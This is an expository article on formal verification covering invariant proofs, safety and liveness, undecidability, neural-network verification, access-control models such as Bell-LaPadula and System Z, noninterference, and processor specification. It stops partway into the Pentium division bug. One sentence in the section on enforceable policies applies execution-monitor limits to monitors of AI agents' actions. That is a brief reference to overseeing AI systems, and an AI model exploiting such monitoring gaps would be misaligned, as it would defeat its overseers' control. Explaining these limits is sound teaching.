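# Formal verification of computing systems and its limits for neural networks

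## What a specification, a proof and a neural network are

Formal verification is mathematical proof, checked by machine, that a model of a computing system meets its specification. The specification is a precise statement of which behaviours the system may show. Engineers have verified processor designs, compilers and operating-system kernels such as seL4 in this way, and researchers are now trying to do the same for neural networks, the trained programs behind image recognition and chatbots. A successful verification proves that the model meets the specification in every case the theorem covers. However, the model may leave out something that matters about the real machine, and the specification may differ from what people wanted. Donaldson (2026) points out that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification.

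Formal verification works best where a system has a short list of operations, as a kernel does, and someone can write a rule for each. A trained neural network is a formula with up to billions of numbers, and nobody has managed to write a specification for most of what people want from one.

### States, operations and runs

A proof about a system requires a mathematical description of it. This is usually a state machine, which has a set of states, a start state and a list of operations that lead from one state to another. A state records everything that matters about the system at one moment. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, treats a program's state as an assignment of values to its variables. A run is a sequence of states that begins at the start state, where each later state follows from the one before it by a single operation. A state is reachable if some run arrives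 at it. The operations available to the machine at any moment depend only on its present state.

A machine can have many different runs because in many states more than one operation is possible. A user may type anything, a part may fail, or two processes may act in either order. In an example from Lamport, several processes share a counter that starts at 0, and each adds 1 to it in two steps, first reading the counter and then writing back the number it read plus one. If each of N processes finishes before the next begins, the counter ends at N. If all of them read 0 before any of them writes, it ends at 1. Every value in between is also possible. Ten processes can interleave their twenty steps in about 2.4 quadrillion orders, so a programmer who tests the code a thousand times may never see the orders that give a wrong count.

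A specification is a set of runs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property of a program in this way, and a program has the property when all of its runs belong to the set. This is a strict requirement, and Lamport admits that a program that did the right thing 99.99% of the time would be good enough for most personal purposes, and that extensive testing can make many programs this reliable. Testing usually cannot do this for programs with several processes. Such a program may work for years and then fail often, because a small change in the hardware or the operating system causes events to happen in orders that never occurred before.

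A proof covers every possible run of a program, whereas testing examines only some of them. As Edsger Dijkstra, a founder of the theory of programming, remarked in a line Donaldson repeats, tests can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. Formal verification uses formal proofs, which are detailed enough for a computer to check. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguishes these from informal proofs, which are rigorous enough to convince an intelligent sceptic.

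### A proof by invariant

MIT OpenCourseWare's *State Machines* (2015), a textbook chapter, uses a puzzle to show how a finite proof can cover runs of any length. A player has a fountain and two empty jugs, with capacities of nine gallons and three gallons. The player may fill a jug to the brim, empty it, or pour one jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. The question is whether the player can ever have exactly four gallons in the larger jug.

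Trying out moves doesn't settle the question, because the player can go on forever. The statement *both jugs hold a multiple of three gallons* is true of the starting state, in which both hold zero. The next step is to go through the operations one by one, assuming each time that the statement is true beforehand.

- Filling leaves nine gallons in the big jug or three in the small one, and does not touch the other jug.
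- Emptying leaves zero.
- Pouring moves either everything in the first jug, which is a multiple of three, or just enough to fill the second jug. That amount is nine or three minus a multiple of three, so it is a multiple of three as well. Adding it to one jug and taking it from the other leaves multiples of three in both.

No operation can make the statement false, so it is true after one operation, then after two, and by induction after any number. Four is not a multiple of three, so the player never gets four gallons. This proof requires checking each operation only once, without listing the possible runs.

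An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted operation. Robert Floyd, then at Carnegie Tech, formulated the invariant principle in 1967. The principle is close to obvious, but according to MIT OpenCourseWare, Floyd was excited by how widely such a simple method could be used to verify programs.

In the original puzzle the big jug holds five gallons, and the claim is false. Suppose we fill the big jug, fill the small one from it, empty the small one, and pour the remaining two gallons into it. If we then refill the big jug and use it to top up the small one, four gallons remain in the big jug. Because the claim is about all runs, this one run is enough to refute it.

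The hard part of the method is finding the invariant. The obvious candidate for the nine-gallon puzzle, "the big jug does not hold four gallons", is true in every reachable state, yet the induction fails on it. If the big jug held one gallon and the small jug three, the candidate would be true, but one pour would make it false. No run reaches that state, but the candidate does not exclude it, so the prover must find a stronger statement that does. Abel, Chapman and Demaine (2024), in *Lecture 04*, show the same search on a sliding-tile puzzle. The number of pairs of tiles in the wrong order is not an invariant, because vertical moves can change it. Whether that number is odd or even never changes, and this proves the puzzle unsolvable. They call the choice of invariant a bit of an art, and Lamport writes that it comes only with practice.

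Proofs about real programs need more bookkeeping. The example in Lamport's 1977 paper is a buffer with limited room, into which one process puts messages while another takes them out. The claim is that the first process never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one. Each process has three steps: it tests whether it may proceed, moves a message, and updates a counter. Between the second and third steps, the counters disagree with the true contents of the buffer, so the invariant has to include where each process is in its code. The proof attaches a condition to each of these places and shows that if the condition before a step is true, the condition after it will be true too. It then shows that no step of one process can make a condition attached to the other false. Checking each of the six steps against a handful of conditions covers every order in which the two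 processes can run.

### Safety and liveness

Invariants establish that something never happens. Users also want some things to happen, such as a program finishing or a request getting an answer. In 1977, Lamport named the first kind of requirement safety and the second liveness. Safety received a rigorous definition in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider gave one for liveness in 1985 (Lamport, 2024, *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*).

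A safety property, in this technical sense, is a requirement that some bad event never happens, such as two processes using the same printer at once or a program stopping with a wrong answer. Every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right, so an observer can identify the step at which the violation occurred. A liveness property is a requirement for which every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. One example is the requirement that a program eventually finishes. However long the program has run, it may still finish, so an observer can never report a violation.

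Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property. For any set P of runs, the safety property contains P plus every other run whose finite beginnings can each be extended to a run in P. The liveness property contains all runs except those added to P. The runs that satisfy both are exactly those in P. For an ordinary program, full correctness splits into the safety property "it never stops with a wrong answer" and the liveness property "it stops".

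Liveness needs a different kind of proof, which usually relies on a quantity that cannot keep falling forever. Abel and colleagues consider a sorting method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order. Each swap lowers the number of wrongly ordered pairs by one. A list of n items has at most n(n − 1)/2 such pairs, so the method stops after at most that many swaps.

"Safety" here has a narrower meaning than in everyday use. A safety property rules out only the bad event that the specification's writer chose to name, and Lamport notes that a program that does nothing satisfies most such properties. A liveness proof can show that a program will finish, but the program may still take a billion years. Lamport defends such proofs as useful in practice because seeing why a program must finish requires understanding what it still has to do, which helps in judging whether it will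 finish soon enough.

### Why no tool can verify everything

An ideal verifier would take any program and any specification and determine whether the program meets the specification. Soundness and completeness describe how close a real verifier comes to this. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every property it accepts. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a tool that always returns "don't know" is sound.

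Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no tool can have both for programs in general. If some programs have a certain property of what they compute and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it ever stops. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program ever outputs the number 4. Given some program Q, one could write a new program that runs Q silently and then outputs 4. The new program outputs 4 only if Q stops, so the tool could be used to tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

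The theorem applies to a single procedure meant to work for all programs. People can still prove properties of particular programs, as the jugs and the message buffer illustrate, but a search for a proof is not guaranteed to end. Tool builders handle this by restricting the systems their tools accept, allowing "don't know" as an answer, or asking people for help.

A model checker explores every reachable state of a model and either confirms that the model meets its specification or returns a run that violates it. People have to write the model and keep it small, say a few processes and a few messages in transit, because the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components. They must then judge whether the result also holds for the larger system.

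An automatic solver searches for values that make a logical formula true. To verify a property, people give the solver a formula that describes a violation of it. If no values make that formula true, the property holds. For programs with loops, people usually supply the invariants and the conditions that must hold before and after each routine. The solvers can be sensitive to trivial changes, and Donaldson describes proofs that stop working after someone renames a variable.

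A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq, checks an argument that someone has written out in full. It can handle arguments as intricate as its users have the patience to write, but writing them takes a lot of work. According to Donaldson, CompCert, a verified C compiler, has 42,000 lines, of which about 6,000 are the compiler and 32,000 are the proof that it is correct. Language models have begun to do much of this writing.

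Verification tools are software, and they have bugs too. Donaldson's group tested commercial tools that check whether two hardware designs are equivalent. Companies rely on these checkers when they approve chip designs for production. The group gave them pairs of designs that were constructed to be equivalent. Some checkers failed to prove true equivalences, and some could be led to prove false ones. The vendors have since fixed the bugs.

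### Neural networks

A feed-forward neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, built in layers. With two layers the whole of it fits in one formula:

N(x) = A₂ · ReLU(A₁ · x + b₁) + b₂, where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Here x is the input, A₁ and A₂ are tables of numbers called weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of numbers called biases. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number in a list with zero. Deeper networks repeat the inner part, using the output of one layer as the input of the next.

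*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two small networks of this form. The first computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger and 0 otherwise, so the network returns the larger of its two inputs. This one-sentence argument is a complete proof. The second network has the same shape with weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and what it computes is much less clear. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), all close to the larger input. For (0, −10), however, it returns about 10.06, although the larger input is 0. A tester who tried only the first three pairs might well conclude, wrongly, that the network always returns approximately the larger number.

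Networks in use resemble the second example, because nobody picks their weights by hand. Training starts from more or less random weights, runs the network on examples and measures the error with a formula called a loss function. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The resulting weights do well on the examples, but training produces no statement of what the network does on other inputs.

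Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying networks like these, because a feed-forward network finishes after a fixed number of arithmetic steps. Bollig proves that, for ReLU networks, a procedure can decide any property expressible with linear inequalities and the usual logical connectives. The time the procedure takes and the difficulty of finding a property worth checking are separate problems.

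A language model is a larger network with a design called the transformer. It maps a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a probability for each possible next token. Its last step is usually the softmax function, which turns a list of scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities by dividing e raised to each score by the sum of all those powers. To produce text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again.

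This loop is also a state machine. Its state is the text so far, and its only operation appends a token. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so if the program draws from the full list of tokens, every text is reachable and no invariant can exclude any. A program that always takes the most probable token has far fewer runs. The texts it can reach depend on all the weights together, and there is no short list of rules to check as there was for the jugs.

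## Rules for who may do what: access matrices and security models

Nobody can specify what every program on a general-purpose computer should do, because users keep adding new ones. When many people began sharing one machine in the 1960s, designers still needed some guarantee about its behavior. They settled for a narrower specification, a list of the operations that could harm someone else with a rule for when each is allowed. The same rules apply to a payroll program and a game. In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) lists the harms they had in mind: one user may destroy or change another's data, read it without permission, or use up the disk or the processor. He adds that programs pose the same dangers to each other, since an error in one module can ruin another.

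### The access matrix

Butler Lampson's access matrix is a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. A subject is whatever acts, such as a user or a program running for that user (Lampson's own word is "domain"). An object is anything that needs protection, such as a file. Each cell lists what the subject may do to the object. With two users and two files, the matrix might look like this:

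| | plan | notice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | owner, read, write | read |
| Bob | | owner, read, write |

When a program running for Bob tries to read the plan, the system looks in Bob's row under "plan", finds nothing and refuses.

The matrix is part of the machine's state, so there must also be rules for changing it. In Lampson's scheme, the owner of an object may add any entry to that object's column. A subject may pass on an entry it holds only if the entry is marked with a copy flag. If every entry could be passed on, an untested program could give away access to everything its user had lent it. A subject with "control" over another may remove entries from the other's row. The protection system attaches no meaning to any entry except "owner", so the program that handles files defines what "read" means.

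Most cells in an access matrix are empty, so real systems store it by row or by column. Storing it by row gives each subject a list of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and the operations its holder may perform on it, and some processors now check these tokens in hardware. Storing the matrix by column gives each object an access control list, which records the subjects that may use the object and what each may do with it.

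### The reference monitor

An access matrix protects a system only if some component checks it at every access. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) specified that component for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. Anderson's panel thought sharing might cut the cost of running systems with classified data by 20 to 40 percent. The obstacle was the threat of a malicious user with a legitimate account. Every known "tiger team", a group that tries to break into a system to test it, had succeeded.

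The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference by any program to data, devices or other programs. It has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter the monitor can switch off the protection.
- It must check every access. If some program runs without checks, that program belongs to the security mechanism and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
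- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson applies these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory. To read or print a file, however, the program called the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran without that restriction. The supervisor itself did not qualify as the monitor, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had broken into it several times.

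The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold, and the third requirement is to keep it small. Anderson's concept relies on correct identification of each user, working hardware and guards who protect the building. It also doesn't specify which accesses to allow. In *The Foundations of Computer Security* (1986), Donald Good complained that he had never seen a rigorous proof that a reference monitor makes a system secure. His research group had built and verified two secure communication systems without a reference monitor.

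### The Bell-LaPadula model

Suppose the plan is a military secret. Bob, who may not read it, lets Alice write to his notice and gives her a program that looks useful. When Alice runs the program, it has all her permissions, so it can read the plan and copy it into the notice, where Bob reads it. The matrix allowed each of these accesses. A program that does hidden work like this is called a Trojan horse, and rules that owners can relax at will do not stop it.

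Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a series of reports for the MITRE Corporation that added rules no owner can relax. In 1985 McLean, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, restated the resulting model compactly. It is a state machine, and its state has these parts:

- b is the set of accesses now in progress. Each is a triple (s, o, x), meaning that subject s has access to object o in mode x.
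- M is an access matrix.
- f assigns security levels. Each subject s has a clearance f_s(s) and a current level f_c(s), which is never above the clearance. Each object o has a classification f_o(o).

The modes that matter here are *read*, *append* (adding to a file without seeing it) and *write* (which includes seeing it). A state is secure if every triple (s, o, x) in b meets three conditions, where ≥ means "at least as high as":

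1. **Simple security:** if x is read or write, then f_s(s) ≥ f_o(o).
2. **The \*-property** (pronounced "star property"): f_c(s) ≥ f_o(o) if x is read, f_c(s) = f_o(o) if x is write, and f_c(s) ≤ f_o(o) if x is append.
3. **Discretionary security:** x appears in the cell M[s, o].

People usually summarise the first two conditions as "no read up" and "no write down". The model exempts certain trusted subjects from the \*-property.

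In the example, let the plan be secret and the notice unclassified. Alice has a secret clearance and Bob has none. If every cell of M permits everything, the levels alone leave these accesses:

| | plan (secret) | notice (unclassified) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, working at secret | read, write, append | read |
| Alice, working at unclassified | append | read, write, append |
| Bob | append | read, write, append |

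Bob's Trojan horse now fails because it can read the plan only while Alice works at secret and write to the notice only while she works at unclassified.

The Basic Security Theorem extends this from single states to whole runs. Every reachable state is secure if the first state is secure, no operation adds an access that breaks a condition, and any operation that changes levels or permissions withdraws any access the change makes improper. For instance, if Alice drops from secret to unclassified, the system must withdraw her access to the plan. The proof is the same invariant argument used for the jugs, with "this state is secure" as the invariant.

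The US Department of Defense based its certification of computers on models of this kind. Its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1983 sorted systems into four divisions, from D (lowest) to A (highest). From class B1 upwards, developers had to supply an informal or formal model of the security policy, according to *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems* (1992) from the National Computer Security Center (NCSC), which ran the evaluations. *The specification and modeling of computer security* (McLean, 1990) calls the Bell-LaPadula model the backbone of the evaluation process.

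### System Z

John McLean, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, thought the theorem gave no reason for confidence in the model. In his 1985 note he reversed the rule about writing, so that subjects could write to files at or below their own level and thus copy secrets into unclassified files. He then proved the same theorem for the reversed model, with almost the same proof. The argument works for any definition of a secure state because it uses only induction over states.

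*Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) went further and described a system that meets Bell and LaPadula's conditions but protects nothing. This system, called System Z, has one operation. Whenever a subject asks for any access to any object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in the matrix and grants the access. If Bob asks to read the plan, the plan becomes unclassified, "read" is added to his cell, and he reads it. Everything is now at one level and the matrix permits what Bob is doing, so the new state meets all three conditions and System Z is secure under the model's definition.

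A more realistic system can have the same gap. Suppose Alice's program reads the plan, keeps a copy in working memory, lowers its current level and then writes the copy to the notice. The system closes the plan when the level drops, so each state is secure even though the secret leaks. As McLean remarks, lowering levels freely is a problem if programs can retain what they have read.

Some defenders replied that the model implicitly forbids changes of level, a principle called tranquility. McLean answered that the 1976 version never mentions tranquility, that one of its example rules violates the principle, and that a system whose levels could never change would be too rigid to use. He proposed restricting operations as well as states. An operation that grants an access may not change any level, and one that changes a level may change nothing else. This excludes System Z, but McLean was not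 satisfied because someone could still declassify a file whenever nobody had it open. He suspected that there are several concepts of security, each suited to some applications, with no single underlying definition.

Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, accepted that System Z meets the definition but denied that this is a flaw. He wrote that the model covers three facets of security and was never presented as covering them all. Designers who dislike System Z's operation can add a rule against it, and the first report of 1973 had included one. Other designers may want the operation. Bell imagines a portable computer used by soldiers at a forward post that is about to be overrun. The computer overwrites every file and then marks them all unclassified. The model represents only the change of levels, not the overwriting.

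This example also counts against Bell. If the overwriting is invisible, the model does not distinguish a computer that wipes its secrets from one that publishes them. His defence holds for a designer who uses the model as an aid to thought and asks about each odd rule, but not for a certifier who takes conformity to the model as proof of security, a use the criteria encouraged. McLean quotes the criteria's assertion that the \*-property is enough to stop Trojan horses from compromising information, which System Z refutes. Good also concluded that the fault lay in the test for accepting a system.

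### Whether a right can leak

Most systems outside the military have no security levels, and owners grant rights as they see fit. Before granting a right, an owner may want to know who could end up with it. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether a general procedure could determine this.

In their model, the state is an access matrix and the operations are commands. A command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they all do, carries out a fixed list of steps. Each step can enter or delete a right in a cell, create or destroy a subject, or create or destroy an object. For example, the command that an owner uses to let a friend read a file checks for "own" in the cell (owner, file) and enters "read" into the cell (friend, file). Commands contain no loops and do no arithmetic.

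A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Many systems are designed for sharing, so a leak is not always bad. To make the safety test useful, an owner first removes everyone trusted with the right from the matrix, then checks whether the remaining subjects can leak it.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer this for every system. The proof builds a Turing machine, the idealised computer behind Turing's theorem, out of access rights. Such a machine has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head positioned at one cell, and a finite set of internal states. The matrix represents it as follows:

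- Each tape cell is a subject, and each subject has the right "own" over the next one, which puts them in order.
- If a cell contains the symbol X, its subject has a right named X over itself.
- If the head is at that cell and the machine is in state q, the subject also has a right named q over itself.

Suppose the Turing machine has the rule "in state q, reading X, write Y, move left and go to state p". The matching command takes two subjects, s and s′, and checks that s owns s′ and that s′ has the rights q and X over itself. It then replaces those two rights with Y and gives s the right p over itself. Rules that move the head right work similarly, except that when the head moves past the last tape cell represented so far, the command creates a new subject. At most one command applies at any moment, so the matrix simulates the machine step by step. The right named after the machine's final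 state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no procedure can decide for every machine whether it will.

Simulating a Turing machine that can run any program written on its tape gives a stronger result. The commands for this simulation form one fixed protection system, and no procedure can sort all of that system's starting matrices into safe and unsafe. As with Rice's theorem, proofs about particular systems remain possible. Harrison and colleagues expected that people working on operating-system verification already knew they would have to restrict their cases.

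The question remains undecidable even if commands can't delete or destroy anything, according to the lecture *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. It becomes decidable if commands can't create anything, because only finitely many matrices are then possible. However, it is still as hard as any problem that a computer can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, and every known method for solving it can take exponential time.

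The question is also decidable if each command performs a single step. No command can then both create a subject and give it a right, so new subjects start out indistinguishable and one of them can stand in for all. The original proof used this to limit the number of commands in a shortest leak, so that a program can search for one. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a mistake in the proof that several textbooks had copied. The proof assumes that deleting a right never helps to cause a leak. But if every cell already holds the right and no command can create new cells, a leak requires one command to delete the right from a cell and another to put it back. Tripunitara and Li gave a new proof, so the result stands. It has little practical use, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two steps.

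The take-grant model is more useful. Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder published an analysis of it in 1976, and Matt Bishop's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* notes that the question can be answered in linear time under this model. It has four fixed rules instead of arbitrary commands. A subject with the "take" right over another may copy any right the other holds. A subject with the "grant" right over another may give it any right of its own. Subjects may also create new nodes, with any rights over them, and give up rights they have.

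If every node is a subject and all of them cooperate, Alice can get a right to a file exactly when a chain of take and grant rights links her to someone who already has it. The links can point in either direction. For example, suppose Bob has the right to read a file and has "take" over Alice, but Alice has no rights over Bob. Alice creates a new node and gives herself take and grant over it. Bob takes the grant right over this node from Alice and uses it to give the node his right to read the file. Alice then takes that right from the node. Deciding whether a right can spread therefore means looking for a path in a graph.

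### Noninterference

All these models track who has access to which object, but information can also travel without any forbidden access. Suppose Alice, working at the secret level, creates a file called "north". Bob tries to create a file with the same name, and the system tells him the name is taken. He has learned something about what Alice did without reading anything secret. A Trojan horse running under Alice's account could send him a whole document this way, by either creating or not creating a file with an agreed name for each bit.

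In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, of the research institute SRI, proposed a definition that catches this. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does can influence what the second group sees afterwards, as SRI puts it in substance. To state this as a formula, let w be any sequence of commands from all users. Let purge(w) be the same sequence without the commands of the first group, H. Let out(u, w) be what user u sees after w. Then H does not interfere with the second group, L, if

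out(u, w) = out(u, purge(w)) for every sequence w and every user u in L.

In the file-name example, w is "Alice creates north, Bob creates north", and Bob sees that his command is refused. When Alice's command is removed, he sees that it succeeds. The outputs differ, so the system fails the test.

System Z fails it too, because what Bob reads in the plan depends on what Alice wrote there. If the model includes file contents, the definition also distinguishes System Z from Bell's computer at the forward post, where Bob finds a blank plan after triggering the wipe, whatever Alice had written in it.

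A proof of noninterference can again proceed one operation at a time, using a relation between states that "look the same" to L. The prover shows that such states give L the same outputs, that a command from H never changes how the state looks to L, and that any other command, applied to two states that look the same to L, leads to two that still do. Induction extends this to command sequences of any length. The confidentiality theorem for the seL4 kernel is of this general kind.

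Noninterference is strict enough to rule out an encryption device that works correctly. The device takes in secret messages and sends coded ones over an open network, so its output depends on the secrets. In *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies* (1992), John Rushby extended the definition to policies under which information may pass from one place to another only through a named intermediary. Noninterference also covers only the outputs in the model. If the model leaves out how long each answer takes, Bob may still learn secrets by timing the answers. A leak through an effect that the model omits is called a side channel.

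### What a monitor can enforce

A reference monitor decides whether to allow each access when a program requests it. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that if a mechanism can only watch a program run and stop it, every policy it can enforce is a safety property in the technical sense.

At each step, the monitor's decision can depend only on what has happened so far. If a run breaks the policy, the monitor must stop it after some finite beginning, and it would also stop every other run with the same beginning. So if the monitor must never stop an acceptable run, the policy must forbid every continuation of that beginning. A policy that meets this condition for every run that breaks it is called a safety property.

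Schneider describes such monitors as automata, state machines that read the program's actions one by one. An automaton for the rule "send nothing after reading the plan" needs two states. It starts in the first and moves to the second when the program reads the plan. In the second state, it stops the program if the program tries to send something.

A monitor of this kind cannot enforce "every request eventually gets an answer," because that is a liveness property. It cannot enforce noninterference either, because noninterference compares a run with what would have happened without certain commands, and the monitor observes only the actual run. Designers can substitute a stricter rule about single runs, such as the one about the plan, but it will also stop programs that were going to send something harmless. Designers of monitors for AI agents' actions face the same choice.

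A monitor that can also insert actions or hold them back can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. But Basin et al. (2012) point out that a monitor may be able to see some events but not prevent them. For example, "answer within ten seconds" is a safety property, since a violation is clear once ten seconds have passed without an answer, but a monitor that can only stop the program cannot prevent that violation because it cannot keep time from passing.

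## How processors are specified and checked

The operating system fills in tables of permissions, and the processor checks each memory access against them, because checking every access in software would make programs far too slow. Any proof about memory protection in software therefore assumes that the processor does these checks correctly.

### Privilege modes and page tables

A processor runs ordinary programs in user mode and the core of the operating system in supervisor mode. Only code running in supervisor mode can use instructions that could change the protection. When a program tries one in user mode, the processor traps, which means it stops the program, switches to supervisor mode and continues at an address the operating system chose in advance. Programs also trap on purpose to ask the operating system for a service. Every trap leads to the operating system's code, so a program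 cannot enter supervisor mode and keep running its own code.

Page tables protect memory. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations before it reads or writes. In RISC-V, an open processor architecture, one common scheme uses 39-bit virtual addresses, enough for 512 GiB. The last 12 bits give a position within a page of 4,096 bytes. The processor uses the other 27 bits, nine at a time, to find the page's entry through three levels of tables. The entry records the page's physical location and whether the program may read, write or execute it. If the entry is missing or does not permit the access, the processor traps.

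Suppose Alice's program has the secret plan in memory. If no entry in Bob's tables leads there, Bob's program has no address for the plan. It cannot add an entry, because the operating system keeps the tables in memory that user programs cannot write to. If the operating system fills in the tables correctly, the hardware checks every access and resists tampering, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. The seL4 proofs are about the kernel software and assume that the hardware works as documented.

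Sometimes people want to run a whole operating system as if it were an ordinary program, for example to let several customers share one machine. A virtual machine monitor makes this possible. It alone runs in supervisor mode, and each guest operating system runs in user mode, where it should behave as it would on a machine of its own, apart from timing and the amount of memory. In 1974 Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg gave a condition under which designers can build such a monitor. It uses two definitions:

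- An instruction is *privileged* if it traps in user mode but not in supervisor mode.
- An instruction is *sensitive* if it can change the mode or the memory available to the program, or if its effect depends on the mode or on where the program sits in physical memory.

Their theorem is that a monitor is possible if every sensitive instruction is privileged. The guest's other instructions can run directly on the hardware, since by definition they have the same effect in either mode. Each sensitive instruction traps, and the monitor works out what the instruction would have done on a real machine and updates the guest's state to match. Each instruction therefore has the right effect, and by induction so does a program of any length.

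The PDP-10, a computer of that period, did not meet the condition because its instruction for returning to user mode did not trap when executed in user mode. If a guest operating system used the instruction to start one of its own programs, the monitor would not detect the switch and would keep treating that program as the guest's supervisor. The essay *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades* calls the theorem the most important result in computer science that people have persistently ignored.

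### The architecture as a specification

An instruction-set architecture specifies the processor behaviour that programs rely on. It covers the registers, the memory and what each instruction does to them, but not how the circuits do it, so a company can redesign its chips without breaking old programs. A chip meets this abstract specification if its more detailed design is a refinement of it, which means that the specification allows everything the design can do.

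For a long time these specifications were mostly prose. Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues (2019) report in *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS* that the Arm manual was 6,300 pages long and Intel's 4,700. Nobody could run such a document to check whether it allowed a particular result. Arm had already converted the pseudocode in its manual into a machine-readable language. Armstrong and colleagues translated this into Sail, their language for describing architectures, and wrote Sail models of simpler architectures by hand.

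The Sail definition of the RISC-V instruction that loads a value from memory has these steps:

1. Add the constant in the instruction to the contents of a register. The sum is the virtual address.
2. Check the address's alignment, and raise an exception if the processor requires alignment and the address lacks it.
3. Translate the address through the page tables, and raise an exception if that fails.
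4. Read one, two, four or eight bytes from the physical address and put them in the destination register.

From these definitions, software generates both an emulator and a version for proof assistants. The emulator lets people test the specification by running real programs on it. Armstrong and colleagues started entire operating systems this way:

| Architecture | Lines of Sail | Operating systems started |
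|---|---|---|
| Armv8.3-A (Arm's internal version) | 30,000 | Linux |
| RISC-V | 5,000 | seL4, Linux |
| MIPS | 2,000 | FreeBSD |
| CHERI-MIPS | 4,000 | FreeBSD |

The Arm model is the most intricate. While booting Linux, it made about 800 internal function calls per instruction on average. The models have grown since. *Fixing the Foundations with Semantics and Capabilities* (Sewell, 2019) lists a 125,000-line model of Armv8.5-A.

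Writing the Sail model of RISC-V exposed mistakes in the prose specification's account of page faults, and bugs in the address translation of Spike, a simulator that many engineers used as their reference. The model has since become an official specification, RISC-V International's *Formal Specification of the RISC-V ISA*, whose version 0.10 came out in February 2026 (RISC-V International, 2026). The model is a large program and still has errors, for instance in deciding which vector instructions are valid.

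### Comparing a circuit with its specification

Engineers write a processor design in a hardware description language such as Verilog. This register-transfer level (RTL) description gives the contents of every register after each clock tick as a function of the register contents and inputs just before it. The design is therefore already a state machine, and software can translate it into logical formulas.

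Take a circuit with three input bits a, b and c that should output 1 when at least two of them are 1. Adders need this to work out what to carry. The specification in logic is

S = (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c)

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Suppose the designer has built

C = (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ (a ⊕ b))

where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two". To compare them, an engineer forms D = S ⊕ C, which is true exactly when the outputs differ, and gives it to an automatic solver. The solver reports that no values of a, b and c make D true, which proves that the circuit is correct. If the designer had instead built (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c), the solver would return a = 0, b = 1, c = 1, for which the output should be 1 but is 0.

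A person can check eight inputs by hand, but a floating-point instruction with two 80-bit operands has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs. Solvers can handle many such problems because they rule out inputs in groups. If the values of two bits already make the formula false, the solver discards every input with those values. *rvsail*, which uses a solver to compare RISC-V circuits with the Sail specification, took 17 milliseconds to check one instruction used in cryptography. Multiplication and division are much harder to check, so engineers have to split them into smaller problems.

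*Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) describes symbolic simulation, Intel's main method. An ordinary simulator feeds zeros and ones into the design and follows them from gate to gate, while a symbolic simulator feeds in names. If the inputs of an "and" gate are a and b, its output is the expression a ∧ b. After a few clock ticks, the circuit's output is an expression in the names of its inputs, and the engineer compares this with the specification. Signals that should not affect the output get the value X, for unknown. An "and" gate with inputs 0 and X outputs 0, but one with inputs 1 and X outputs X. If the circuit's output is correct with these signals set to X, it is correct whatever their actual values are.

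The simulation starts from an arbitrary state, so the engineers may need an invariant, as with the jugs, to exclude states the processor can never reach. They prove the invariant separately.

### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician who was adding reciprocals of prime numbers, noticed that Intel's new Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. It calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

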